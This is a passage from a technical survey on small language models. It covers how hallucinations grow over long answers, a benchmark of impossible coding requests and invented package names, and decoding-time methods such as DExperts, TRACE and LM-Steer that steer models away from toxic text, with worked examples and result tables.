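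Even in that narrower sense, the relative rise overstates the difference, because a model that starts with many errors has little room to make more. If 63 percent of claims are unsupported at the start, that share can grow by at most 59 percent in relative terms before reaching 100 percent. The preprint's most striking figure, a 39-fold growth in degradation, comes from biographies and compares Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-32B. The smaller model starts with 90.1 percent of its claims unsupported, so its relative rise could not have exceeded 11 percent. By the end of the biographies, about 95 percent of the smaller model's claims are unsupported, compared with about 45 percent of the larger model's.

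The pattern remains when measured in odds, which don't have this ceiling. From start to end on LongFact++, the odds that a claim is unsupported multiply by 1.5 for Qwen3-0.6B, 2.7 for Qwen3-4B and 3.1 for Qwen3-32B. Larger models lose more of their initial accuracy, but most of the difference appears below 4 billion parameters. In percentage points, the 4-billion-parameter model loses the most.

Large models had worse results in Chakrabarti's test on less familiar subjects, which used 48 people, places and other entities that users had mentioned in real chatbot conversations. At the start of an answer, Qwen3-32B made unsupported claims 45 percent of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 89 percent. By the end, the rates were about 85 and 92 percent, so the larger model had lost most of its advantage. Qwen3-14B ended at about 70 percent, lower than Qwen3-32B, but the estimates are imprecise because the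 test used so few entities.

One explanation for the rise is that a false statement makes further errors more likely, because the model continues from text that includes it. In answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, Qwen3-0.6B followed a supported claim with an unsupported one 74 percent of the time, and an unsupported claim with another 80 percent of the time. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 29 and 50 percent. The larger model's chance of error increases more after a mistake but remains well below the smaller model's.

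Writers also tend to begin with the best-known facts about a subject and move on to obscure ones, and models may do the same. False claims would then become more common later in an answer even if earlier mistakes had no influence. Chakrabarti reduced later errors by adjusting token probabilities with a larger model, which suggests that the order of facts is not the whole explanation. No person checked a sample of Claude's verdicts on the claims, so the exact rates are less certain than the broad differences between sizes. Comparisons between small and large models should use answers of similar length, because a model that stops early avoids the part where errors are most common.

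### Requests with no right answer

Programming allows a cleaner test of whether models recognise a gap in their knowledge, because some requests cannot be met. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 such requests and gave them to 17 open-weight models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. Some requests were for programs that a theorem rules out, such as one that counts the distinct items in an unlimited stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Others named a plausible software package or function that does not exist. A model passed if it refused or pointed out the problem, but if it noted the problem and wrote the code anyway, the answer counted as a hallucination.

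Overall, the models hallucinated on 54 percent of the requests and refused 31 percent. In the remaining cases they gave a sound answer, for example by correcting a misspelled name. The effect of size depended on the type of request:

| Hallucination rate | Up to 7 billion (4 models) | 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 80 billion or more (5 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical impossibilities | 84% | 49% | 32% |
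| Plausible invented names | 88% | 71% | 61% |
| Invented JavaScript and Rust packages only | 100% | 90% | 85% |

The difference may come from what training text contains. Textbooks explain why certain algorithms are impossible, and a larger model can learn more of these explanations. Hardly any text states that a particular package does not exist, so a model has to infer this from the name's absence in what it has learned. When the request mentioned a nonexistent JavaScript package, dotenv-vault-lite, 16 of the 17 models treated it as real. The largest, DeepSeek-V3.2, supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Such answers are dangerous because an attacker can register the name and publish malicious code under it.

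The groups in the table differ in age and numerical precision as well as size. The four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024, while the five largest date from 2025 and 2026. Dasu and colleagues ran models of up to 32 billion parameters in compressed 4-bit form and larger ones at full precision. Their best-controlled comparison is between the two versions of gpt-oss, which share a training recipe, though only the smaller one ran in compressed form. Both hallucinated on 46 percent of the requests. The 120-billion-parameter version hallucinated slightly less often on theoretical impossibilities (26 against 30 percent) and about as often on plausible names (80 against 79 percent).

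Training can matter more than size here as well. Qwen2.5-Coder hallucinated on 37 percent of the requests and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on 68 percent, though both have 32 billion parameters. Rates were also about 21 percentage points higher when a request was worded like routine documentation work than when it was worded like a casual question or one from a learner.

None of the 17 models counts as a small language model, so the benchmark cannot show how a 2-billion-parameter model would behave. But replacing a small model with a large one would do little to prevent invented packages. Dasu and colleagues recommend checking names against the official package registries, which works with a model of any size. This check would miss some hallucinations, because in 18 percent of those about plausible names, the code used only real components and the false claim was in a comment, a name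 or the explanation.

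## Can a second small model keep a small model from toxic text?

A second small model can guide a small model away from toxic text, as measured by automatic classifiers. The better guides lower expected maximum toxicity by roughly 40 to 60 percent in GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and none of them is larger than the model it steers. The text usually becomes a little less fluent but stays about as varied. Using a larger guide brings a small model no benefit and can badly damage its fluency. But most of the evidence comes from base models, and some published rankings of the methods mix scores from different years.

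### Deriving a guide from Bayes' rule

All the methods in this section combine two quantities for each possible next token: its probability according to the model that writes the text (the writer), and the probability that the text is non-toxic once it includes the token. Let c be the text so far, x a possible next token and a the condition that the text is non-toxic. Bayes' rule then gives

P(x | c, a) ∝ P(x | c) · P(a | c, x)

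The left side is the probability of x if the writer produced only non-toxic text. On the right, the writer supplies P(x | c) and the guide supplies P(a | c, x). The sign ∝ means the products must still be divided by their sum to add up to one.

The guide's factor is the difficult one to compute. An ordinary toxicity classifier would have to run once for every token in the vocabulary, which means tens of thousands of runs per step. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, needed only two runs, because they used a language model as the guide. They trained GPT-2 Medium, with 345 million parameters, on labelled texts that each began with a code for their class. At every step the guide runs once with the non-toxic code and once with the toxic one, and each run gives a probability for every token. If the two classes are equally common, then

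P(a | c, x) = P₊(c, x) / (P₊(c, x) + P₋(c, x))

where P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of the whole text, including x, under the two codes. Krause and colleagues also corrected for the length of the text and raised the result to a power ω greater than 1, which strengthens the guide. In their experiments it steered GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters.

Comparing two codes cancels out what they have in common. A guide trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability under both the positive and the negative code, so the comparison doesn't favor the word. Similarly, a guide trained on web comments need not make the model it steers sound like a commenter.

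Yang and Klein's *FUDGE* (2021) estimates the guide's factor with a classifier that predicts, from the beginning of a text, whether the completed text will have the desired attribute. GeDi's formula classifies the text as it stands, which can be a disadvantage because a beginning like "People like you are all" contains no insult yet but often leads to one.

### One step with DExperts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, split the guide into two language models. The expert learns from non-toxic comments and the anti-expert from toxic ones. As in Wang and colleagues' general formula, the method adds the difference between their logits, z⁺ − z⁻, but here to the logits z of a separate writer:

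P = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Since logits are logarithms of probabilities up to a constant, this amounts to multiplying each of the writer's probabilities by the ratio (P⁺ / P⁻)^α and rescaling. Suppose that a model has written "My neighbour is" and can choose from three tokens. With α = 1, the step works as follows:

| Next token | Writer | Expert | Anti-expert | Expert ÷ anti-expert | Writer × ratio | New probability |
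|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.67 | 0.833 | 0.545 |
| away | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.25 | 0.675 | 0.442 |
| stupid | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.013 |

The toxic token's probability falls from 0.20 to about 0.013. With α = 2, the value Liu and colleagues used, it falls below 0.001. But "away" also rises to 0.52 and overtakes "kind", although neither word is toxic. Stronger steering distorts harmless choices more, which is one reason fluency suffers.

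GeDi's formula would reduce the toxic token less. If the guide gave the same probabilities and had no earlier text to consider, the factors would be 0.63, 0.69 and 0.09, and with ω = 1 the toxic token would end with a probability of 0.034. GeDi multiplies by the probability that a token belongs to the non-toxic class, which never exceeds 1. The ratio in DExperts is the corresponding odds, which have no upper limit, so it can also greatly increase a token's probability.

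To keep the guide models from making nonsensical tokens more likely, Liu and colleagues first applied nucleus sampling to the base model alone, then used the guide models to reweight only the remaining tokens. But if all of those tokens are toxic, the guide models cannot add a harmless alternative.

### Results on GPT-2 Large

The oldest of these methods, PPLM, changes the language model's activations instead of its output probabilities. It comes from Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues' *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) and trains only a small classifier, which takes the language model's last hidden layer as input. Before each token, PPLM computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activations would most improve the classifier's score. It moves the activations in that direction up to ten times, then samples the token from the new probabilities.

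DExperts requires more training. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on comments from Jigsaw, a public collection that human annotators had rated for toxicity. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had called toxic, and the expert on about 1.4 million that no annotator had called toxic. They compared the methods on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with GPT-2 Large generating the text. Diversity is the number of different three-token sequences among the 25 continuations of each prompt, divided by the length of the text.

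| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts) | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 0.86 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.83 |
| Expert writing alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.61 | 0.86 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, small guides | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.83 |
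| DExperts, medium guides | 0.307 | 0.125 | 32.51 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, large guides | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 |

DExperts reduced toxicity the most. With large guides, the toxicity probability fell from 52 to 13 percent, and perplexity rose by about a quarter. Most of this effect comes from the contrast between the two guides, the expert and the anti-expert. When the expert, which was trained on polite comments, wrote the text itself, toxicity hardly fell. Using only the anti-expert reduced toxicity more but made the text less fluent and more repetitive. Further training of GPT-2 Large on the least toxic 2 percent of a web corpus, about 150,000 documents, lowered expected maximum toxicity only to 0.428.

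PPLM had almost no effect in this test. GeDi reduced toxicity but more than doubled perplexity, whereas Krause and colleagues had reported no loss of linguistic quality. But they had steered the larger GPT-2 XL and used greedy decoding with a repetition penalty, while Liu and colleagues sampled from GPT-2 Large.

Human raters also noticed the improvement, though it was smaller than the automatic scores suggest. Liu and colleagues showed raters pairs of continuations for 120 prompts. The raters chose the DExperts text as less toxic 10 percent more often than the unsteered text, and found both equally fluent. A small gap is plausible because each comparison used single continuations of non-toxic prompts, and most such continuations would be harmless without steering, while the automatic measures count the most toxic of 25 continuations.

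Training the guides on about 650 comments took around three minutes on one graphics card and was enough to reduce toxicity to roughly the level of GeDi. The guides also don't need access to the writer's parameters. OpenAI's interface returned only GPT-3 Ada's 100 most probable tokens at each step, but reweighting these lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.525 to 0.293.

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) used a guide that rates text instead of predicting it. They trained GPT-2 Small on two million Jigsaw comments to output a reward between 0 and 1. At each step, the method appends each of the writer's k most probable tokens to the text separately and computes the reward ρ for each result. The new probabilities are softmax(z + βρ), where β sets the strength. In the example above, if both harmless tokens had a reward of 0.9 and the toxic one 0.1, then β = 4 would reduce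 the toxic token's probability from 0.20 to about 0.01.

During training, the guide predicts the rating of the full comment after every token, so it learns to anticipate how a text will end. Errors near the end count more. In a four-token comment, the predictions have weights of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent.

Deng and Raffel rescored all the earlier methods' text with Perspective API, because the classifier changes over time. Reward-augmented decoding had the lowest expected maximum toxicity of any method they compared, including some that retrain the generating model. It also balanced toxicity and perplexity better than GeDi, DExperts or PPLM. Raising β lowered toxicity further but made the text less fluent. The same reward model also worked on Meta's LLaMA models with up to 65 billion parameters. A reward model that rates text is easier to reuse with other models than GeDi or DExperts, whose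 token probabilities must match the generating model's vocabulary.

DetoxiGen needs hardly any additional parameters. Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, made the guide from the writer itself by placing 100 artificial tokens in front of the text. They trained only the numbers that represent these tokens, using Jigsaw's 160,000 toxic comments, so that the model would continue any text in a toxic style. For GPT-2 Large that is about 128,000 numbers. While writing, the model runs once with the artificial tokens and once without them, and the method combines the two results:

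P = P_writer + α(P_writer − P_guide)

This formula uses probabilities instead of logits, which Niu and colleagues found works better. The results can fall below 0 or above 1, so the method cuts them off at those limits and rescales them. With their chosen value of α = 5, a token's probability drops to zero when the guide's probability for it is at least 1.2 times the writer's. If the anti-expert in the table above were the guide, the three tokens would end at 0.56, 0.44 and 0. At this strength, the formula removes many tokens, including any harmless ones that are more common in toxic comments.

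On 1,000 prompts, DetoxiGen lowered GPT-2 Large's expected maximum toxicity from 0.499 to 0.254 and its toxicity probability from 0.400 to 0.115, while perplexity rose only from 25.05 to 27.54. Niu and colleagues list an expected maximum toxicity of 0.314 for DExperts, but their figures for it and the other earlier methods match the 2021 table exactly. Unsteered GPT-2 Large scored lower in their own test than in 2021, so the difference between 0.254 and 0.314 does not measure how much better DetoxiGen is.

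Some newer methods correct whole drafts instead of single tokens. In *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, Pynadath and Zhang (2025) have the model write a draft, then use a classifier's gradients to suggest a replacement token at each position. The model then writes again, with a penalty on tokens whose meaning is far from the suggestions. After several rounds, the method keeps the draft that the classifier rates best. Pynadath and Zhang report better control than earlier methods that revise whole drafts, with similar or better fluency, in about half the time.

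### Estimating how the text will end

A harmless token can make a toxic ending more likely. Suppose the writing model gives "kind" and "such" a probability of 50 percent each after "You are". Five percent of the texts that continue with "kind" turn toxic, compared with 60 percent of those that continue with "such". If a toxic text scores 0.1 and a harmless one scores 1, the average score is 0.955 for "kind" and 0.46 for "such". Multiplying each token's probability by its average score, then rescaling so the two sum to 100 percent, raises "kind" to 67 percent and lowers "such" to 33 percent.

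A guide would have to consider every possible continuation to compute such an average exactly, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. FUDGE and reward-augmented decoding train a model to estimate the average. In *TRACE Back from the Future*, Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) compute it exactly, but for a much simpler model that imitates the writer.

The imitation is a hidden Markov model, which represents a text as a chain of hidden states, one per token. Each state has fixed probabilities for the token it produces and for the state that follows. Weng and colleagues trained one with 4,096 states on 10 million texts sampled from GPT-2 Large. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, it has roughly 220 million parameters, more than GPT-2 Small. The parameter count grows with the vocabulary, and newer language models often have much larger vocabularies.

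TRACE also needs a classifier simple enough to fit into the calculation. It gives each token x a weight w(x) between 0 and 1, and the probability that a text is non-toxic is the product of its tokens' weights. The average product of all future weights, starting from hidden state z at position t, is then

B(t, z) = Σ_z′ P(z′ | z) · [Σ_x P(x | z′) w(x)] · B(t + 1, z′)

with B = 1 at the end of the text. The calculation starts at the last position and works backwards, so it covers every continuation without listing them. The results don't depend on the prompt and can be stored. As the writer produces text, the method updates the probability of each hidden state, averages B over the states and multiplies by the weights of the tokens already present. The result is the guide's factor in Bayes' rule.

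Both parts are crude. The classifier gives a word the same weight in every context, so "kill" counts equally in "kill the lights" and "kill the referee". It also predicts Perspective API's scores much less accurately than a neural classifier does, with an error of 0.386 against 0.007. Weng and colleagues argue that exact averaging over future text makes up for this.

Yidou-Weng, who also led the work on TRACE, and her colleagues improved the imitation in LTLA, a method from November 2025. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (2026) shows that a hidden Markov model makes too little use of earlier text. It makes almost the same predictions after "they fired the coach after just one" as after "they fired the employee after just one", although "season" should be more likely for the coach. LTLA therefore uses a single added layer to estimate the hidden state from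 the language model's activations, then looks ahead as TRACE does.

Their table gives LTLA the lowest toxicity, but most of its rows come from older papers. Every row except LTLA's is identical to one in the TRACE paper. Weng and colleagues took the scores for GeDi, PPLM and DExperts from Liu and colleagues, and those for FUDGE from Kumar and colleagues (2022). The scores for Quark, which trains the writer further using a toxicity reward, came from Lu and colleagues (2022). Weng and colleagues themselves ran DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains the writer on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely.

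| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity (two-token sequences) | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.57 | 0.87 | Weng and colleagues |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 | Liu and colleagues |
| FUDGE | 0.302 | 0.371 | 12.97 | 0.78 | Kumar and colleagues |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.80 | Lu and colleagues |
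| DPO | 0.180 | 0.026 | 21.59 | 0.76 | Weng and colleagues |
| TRACE | 0.163 | 0.016 | 29.83 | 0.85 | Weng and colleagues |
| LTLA | 0.152 | 0.015 | 29.81 | 0.85 | Yidou-Weng and colleagues |

The copied rows are not comparable with the others. Unsteered GPT-2 Large scored 0.527 in 2021 but 0.385 here, so the older scores look too high. In the full table, PPLM appears to raise toxicity by a third, but it lowered toxicity slightly in the study that produced its score. The table therefore cannot show how far TRACE is ahead of DExperts.

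Weng and colleagues ran both TRACE and DPO, so the comparison between them is sound. The version of TRACE in the table also sharpens the guide's estimates during decoding. Without this step, TRACE scored 0.187, about the same as DPO. On Google's Gemma 2B, tested with 1,000 prompts, TRACE lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.359 to 0.189, and DPO lowered it to 0.222. A small model with a guide can therefore match one retrained to avoid toxicity, at least on this measure.

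DPO made the text less varied, and Weng and colleagues take its low perplexity as a sign of repetitive or unnatural writing. Their additional test only partly supports this. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model that rated the Gemma texts from 1 to 5, gave DPO the highest score for fluency (3.94, against 3.72 for TRACE) but rated it slightly below TRACE for diversity (2.86 against 2.94).

LTLA's advantage over DPO, 0.152 against 0.180, is less certain than TRACE's, because the two scores come from different papers. With 10,000 prompts, chance alone would change such an average by less than 0.01, but a change in Perspective API could matter more. LTLA's lead over TRACE is only 0.011 and may not come from the better use of context. Yidou-Weng and colleagues trained LTLA's imitation on GPT-2's continuations of RealToxicityPrompts prompts, while TRACE's learned from text that GPT-2 wrote without prompts.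 (The main text also describes the fall from 0.254 to 0.015 as one in average or maximum toxicity, but the full table lists these values as toxicity probabilities.)

Other results also suggest that a more accurate imitation adds little. For Gemma 2B, training the hidden Markov model on ten times as much text lowered expected maximum toxicity only from 0.195 to 0.189. The classifier may matter more. Weng and colleagues trained it on scores from Perspective API, which also scored the test, so TRACE and LTLA had more direct information about the test than DExperts, whose guide models were trained on human ratings.

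LTLA also worked on longer text, lowering GPT-2 Large's expected maximum toxicity from 0.369 to 0.156 in 1,000-token continuations without raising perplexity. One of the few tests on a tuned small model used Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, which wrote captions for hateful memes. Expected maximum toxicity was 0.249 with a plain request, 0.224 when the prompt asked the model to avoid hateful language, and 0.188 with LTLA. The gain may be smaller partly because tuned models are usually less toxic to begin with.

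### How large should the guide be?

Two studies that used one GPT-2 model to guide another disagreed about how large the guide should be. *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction* (Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen, 2022) found that the smallest guide reduced toxicity most for every generating model. Niu and colleagues found that guides worked best when they were the same size as the generating model. When the sizes differed, a larger guide usually worked better than a smaller one.

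Wingate and colleagues made their guides by prompting rather than training. They ran the same model once after a collection of kind sentences and once after about 900 tokens of racist, sexist and vulgar text, then put the two resulting probabilities for each token into a formula like GeDi's. They tested every pairing of the four GPT-2 sizes with ω = 10 on 2,000 prompts, some of them toxic.

Niu and colleagues tested the same four sizes with DetoxiGen. The first number in each cell is expected maximum toxicity and the second is perplexity:

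| Writer | No guide | Small guide | Medium guide | Large guide | XL guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.511 / 49.9 | 0.264 / 60.5 | 0.306 / 76.8 | 0.318 / 82.9 | 0.330 / 91.0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.514 / 36.9 | 0.338 / 38.4 | 0.280 / 39.7 | 0.313 / 51.0 | 0.331 / 58.6 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.499 / 25.1 | 0.340 / 25.8 | 0.322 / 27.6 | 0.254 / 27.5 | 0.314 / 37.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.508 / 18.2 | 0.352 / 18.5 | 0.339 / 18.8 | 0.313 / 19.8 | 0.278 / 19.8 |

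For every model size tested, toxicity is lowest when the guide is the same size as the model it steers. A large difference in size makes steering less effective, but every pairing is still far less toxic than the unsteered model. Using a larger guide on a smaller model has no advantage once perplexity is taken into account. GPT-2 Small with an XL guide is slightly less toxic than GPT-2 XL with a small guide (0.330 against 0.352), but its perplexity rises by 82 percent, compared with 2 percent for GPT-2 XL.

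Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each method compares. Wingate and colleagues compare two runs of the same guide, so the effects of the guide's size appear in both runs and largely cancel out. DetoxiGen compares the guide with the writer, so if they differ in size, the correction includes differences in how well they predict text as well as in toxicity. Suppose the writer gives a harmless word a probability of 0.40, while a smaller guide gives it 0.25 in both polite and toxic contexts. Comparing the guide's two runs would leave the word's probability unchanged, but DetoxiGen would raise it because the guide predicts the word less well.

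This would also explain the perplexities. A larger guide gives sensible continuations a higher probability than a small writer does, whether or not they are toxic, so subtracting it pushes the writer away from good text. Subtracting a smaller guide from a larger writer has the opposite effect and does little harm to fluency. DExperts also fits the explanation. It compares two guides of the same size, and Liu and colleagues found that the guides' size made little difference to toxicity, though small guides did slightly better.

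The results may disagree partly because smaller guides steer the model more strongly at the same setting. The small DExperts guides produced less fluent text than the larger ones (perplexity of 38.2 against 32.4). Wingate and colleagues reported only toxicity for their pairings, at a single strength, so their smallest guides may also have reduced fluency more. The two sets of guides were also trained differently. No study described here has compared both designs at several strengths and matched them for perplexity, which would separate these explanations.

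For a small writer, the two studies agree. GPT-2 Small was the smallest guide that Wingate and colleagues tested, and it was also the best DetoxiGen guide for a writer of that size. In the DetoxiGen study, it lowered GPT-2 Small's expected maximum toxicity from 0.511 to 0.264, while Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.371 without steering. A steered model with little more than 100 million parameters was therefore less toxic than an unsteered one hundreds of times larger. However, the small model wrote much poorer text, and people would normally use the large model with steering or safety training of its own.

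## Can a small model avoid toxic text without a second model?

A small model can avoid much of its toxic text without a second language model, but the methods that work best still need labelled examples or an outside toxicity classifier. In a 2026 test, steering cut the share of toxic continuations from 6.5 to 0.5 percent in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 6.4 to about 2 percent in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Both models lost little knowledge or fluency. Small models may not be easier to steer than large ones, since the studies that compared sizes disagree and measured different things.

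### Contrasting a model with itself

Changing the sampling settings is the option that takes the least computation. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this on GPT-2 Large with 5,000 ordinary story prompts and 5,000 of the most toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. After the story prompts, a lower temperature and a smaller set of candidate tokens both reduced toxicity, because toxic words were mostly among the unlikely candidates. After the toxic prompts, both changes increased toxicity because toxic words were now among the most likely candidates, so no single setting works for both kinds of prompt.

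Self-debiasing, which Schick, Udupa and Schütze proposed in 2021, changes the ranking of the tokens instead. As *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes it, the model predicts the next token once from the plain text and once with an added description of the unwanted behaviour, such as "sexist" or "violent". The method then suppresses the tokens that the description makes likely.

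Suppose that a model has written "My neighbour is", and that the rule multiplies a token's probability by exp(−10 × increase) whenever the description raises that probability:

| Next token | Plain text | With the description | Increase | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | 0.50 | 0.25 | none | 0.622 |
| away | 0.30 | 0.15 | none | 0.373 |
| stupid | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.005 |

The insult's probability falls almost to zero, while "kind" and "away" keep their ratio of five to three. With this rule, a harmless token loses probability only if the description makes it more likely.

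Self-debiasing needs no labelled data or scorer, only a second run of the same model at each step. But the model has to understand a description of toxic text, and DeepMind's smaller models could not tell toxic comments from harmless ones. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) report similar but indirect evidence in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They told a base model with about one billion parameters to be respectful and unbiased, which is a plain instruction rather than self-debiasing. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model's toxicity barely changed after prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, from 31.2 to 31.0, but fell from 41.4 to 32.1 on ToxiGen.

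Xu and colleagues made the contrast stronger by training a copy of GPT-2 to be toxic, using about 130,000 texts that GPT-2 Large had generated from toxic prompts. At each step, the method takes the original model's ten most likely tokens and favours those that are least likely under the toxic copy. On a scale of 100, average toxicity fell from 49 to 26 after toxic prompts and from 22 to 14 after story prompts. The time per token rose from 0.043 to 0.061 seconds, compared with 0.330 seconds for PPLM.

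The method is called self-detoxification because it needs no outside classifier or labelled corpus, only toxic prompts. The copy is still a second model that has to stay in memory, much like the anti-expert in DExperts. In the experiments, the copy alone also ranked the ten candidates, so the original model's tenth choice could become the most likely token.

### Changing the output embeddings

LM-Steer keeps everything in one model and changes only its last step. A language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the context vector c. It also stores a list of the same length for every token v, the output embedding e_v. The token's logit is the product c · e_v, which is high when the two lists match. Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, replaced this with

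logit(v) = c · (e_v + εWe_v)

where W is a square table of learned numbers and ε sets the strength. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a change like this can reproduce any shift in the style of a model's text.

Training on the Jigsaw comments adjusts W so that a positive ε makes the non-toxic comments more likely and a negative ε makes the toxic ones more likely. The model's own parameters stay fixed. In GPT-2 Large, each embedding has 1,280 numbers, so W has about 1.6 million parameters, or 0.2 percent of the model's size. After training, the method needs neither a classifier nor an extra run of the model.

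This can be more precise than a blocklist. Suppose each vector has two numbers, the first for meaning and the second for rudeness. The embedding of "kind" is (1, 0), the embedding of "stupid" is (0.5, 1), and the context vector after a heated exchange is (2, 1.5). The logits are then 2.0 and 2.5, so "stupid" has a probability of 62 percent. If W removes the rudeness component from every embedding, the logit of "stupid" falls to 1.0 and its probability to 27 percent. In a calm context with the vector (2, 0), the logits are 2.0 and 1.0 with or without the change, so a harmless use of the word is unaffected, whereas a blocklist would lower the word's logit by the same amount in both contexts.

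Han and colleagues tested LM-Steer on the same 10,000 non-toxic prompts that Liu and colleagues had used for DExperts. They also tested a soft blocklist, which learns one fixed bonus or penalty for each token, and LoRA, which trains a small set of additional parameters throughout the model:

| Method | Model | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM-Steer | GPT-2 Small | 0.296 | 0.129 | 36.9 |
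| LM-Steer | GPT-2 Medium | 0.215 | 0.059 | 43.6 |
| LM-Steer | GPT-2 Large | 0.249 | 0.089 | 28.3 |
| Soft blocklist | GPT-2 Large | 0.270 | 0.154 | 18.3 |
| LoRA | GPT-2 Large | 0.365 | 0.210 | 21.1 |

The table omits the scores that Han and colleagues list for unsteered GPT-2 and DExperts because they are identical to those from 2021. The comparison with the soft blocklist is more informative. LM-Steer was less toxic than the blocklist on both measures, but its expected maximum toxicity was only 0.021 lower, and its perplexity was about 50% higher. Much of LM-Steer's benefit may therefore come from making the same words less likely everywhere, as the blocklist does.

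There is no clear trend with model size. The medium model was the least toxic but also the least fluent, which suggests that the same ε had a stronger effect on it. Han and colleagues also applied LM-Steer to the Pythia family, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. At every size, LM-Steer produced less toxic text than the other methods they compared. The approach therefore works on both small and larger models.

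Human readers noticed less of a difference. Four students compared 50 continuations by LM-Steer with 50 by unsteered GPT-2. They judged LM-Steer's text less toxic in 24.5 percent of comparisons and GPT-2's less toxic in 19 percent, and called the rest ties. If every student judged every pair, LM-Steer was favored in 49 judgements and GPT-2 in 38, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Han and colleagues can use a formula to convert a trained W for use in a different model, so a developer with several small models would need to train W only once.

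### Using the model's own activations as a classifier

The last activations of a model often reveal whether the text so far is toxic, even when the model was never trained to classify it. Ko and colleagues use this in SASA, short for self-disciplined autoregressive sampling. They run the model on labelled toxic and non-toxic texts, such as the Jigsaw comments, and record its activations at the last token. They then calculate the average of each group, μ₁ for non-toxic and μ₂ for toxic text, and the spread Σ that the groups share. The best flat boundary between two such groups follows directly from a formula:

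w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂) / 2  and  b = (μ₁ + μ₂) / 2

The boundary passes through b, and w points towards the non-toxic side. No gradual training is necessary.

While the model writes, SASA computes for each candidate token the activations g that would result from adding it. The token's margin, m = w · (g − b) / ‖w‖, is its distance from the boundary, positive on the non-toxic side. A softmax turns the margins into shares π between 0 and 1, and the new probabilities are

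P = softmax(z + βπ)

where z are the original logits. Suppose two tokens are equally likely at first, with margins of 1.5 for "kind" and −1.0 for "stupid". Their shares are 0.92 and 0.08. With β = 5, the logit of "kind" rises by 4.6 and that of "stupid" by 0.4, which leaves the insult with a probability of 1.4 percent. Ko and colleagues derive the formula as the best compromise between a large average margin and staying close to the model's original probabilities.

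SASA was tested on GPT-2 Large and on two Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The main result is from the hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, where SASA had a toxicity score of 0.426, compared with 0.481 for reward-augmented decoding at a similar perplexity. A model therefore appeared to do better alone than with a second model guiding it, but a later rerun did not confirm this.

### Estimating a toxicity gradient

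That rerun comes from *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026). Their own method, TIDE, requires no training. It changes the input embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's words inside the model) rather than the output probabilities.

PPLM can calculate the gradient of its own classifier's score. TIDE's toxicity score comes from an outside service, so the method has to estimate the gradient by trial:

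1. The model continues the prompt, and Perspective API scores the continuation.
2. TIDE adds small random changes to the embeddings, eight different sets for a small model. The model writes a continuation for each set, and Perspective API scores them all.
3. The method averages the random changes, weighting each by how much it raised or lowered the score. In symbols, g = (1/N) Σᵢ Uᵢ · [Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)] / μ, where X are the embeddings, Φ is the toxicity of the resulting text, U are the random changes and μ is their size.
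4. TIDE moves the embeddings a fixed distance in the direction opposite to g, and stops once the continuation scores below 0.5.

Suppose the embeddings were a single number instead of thousands, and the first continuation scored 0.80. Raising the number by 0.1 gives a score of 0.76, and lowering it by 0.1 gives 0.83. The two estimates of the gradient are −0.4 and −0.3, which average −0.35, so the method raises the number to lower the score. Another rule stops the embeddings from moving too far from the original prompt. When Saglam and Kalogerias converted the changed embeddings back to text, they always got the original words.

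The comparison used the 1,199 hardest prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Each cell in the table gives expected maximum toxicity, then perplexity. The results for reward-augmented decoding and SASA are from the strongest setting tested, β = 100.

| Method | GPT-2 Large, temperature 0.1, 3 continuations | GPT-2 Large, temperature 1, 25 continuations | Qwen3-4B, temperature 1, 25 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
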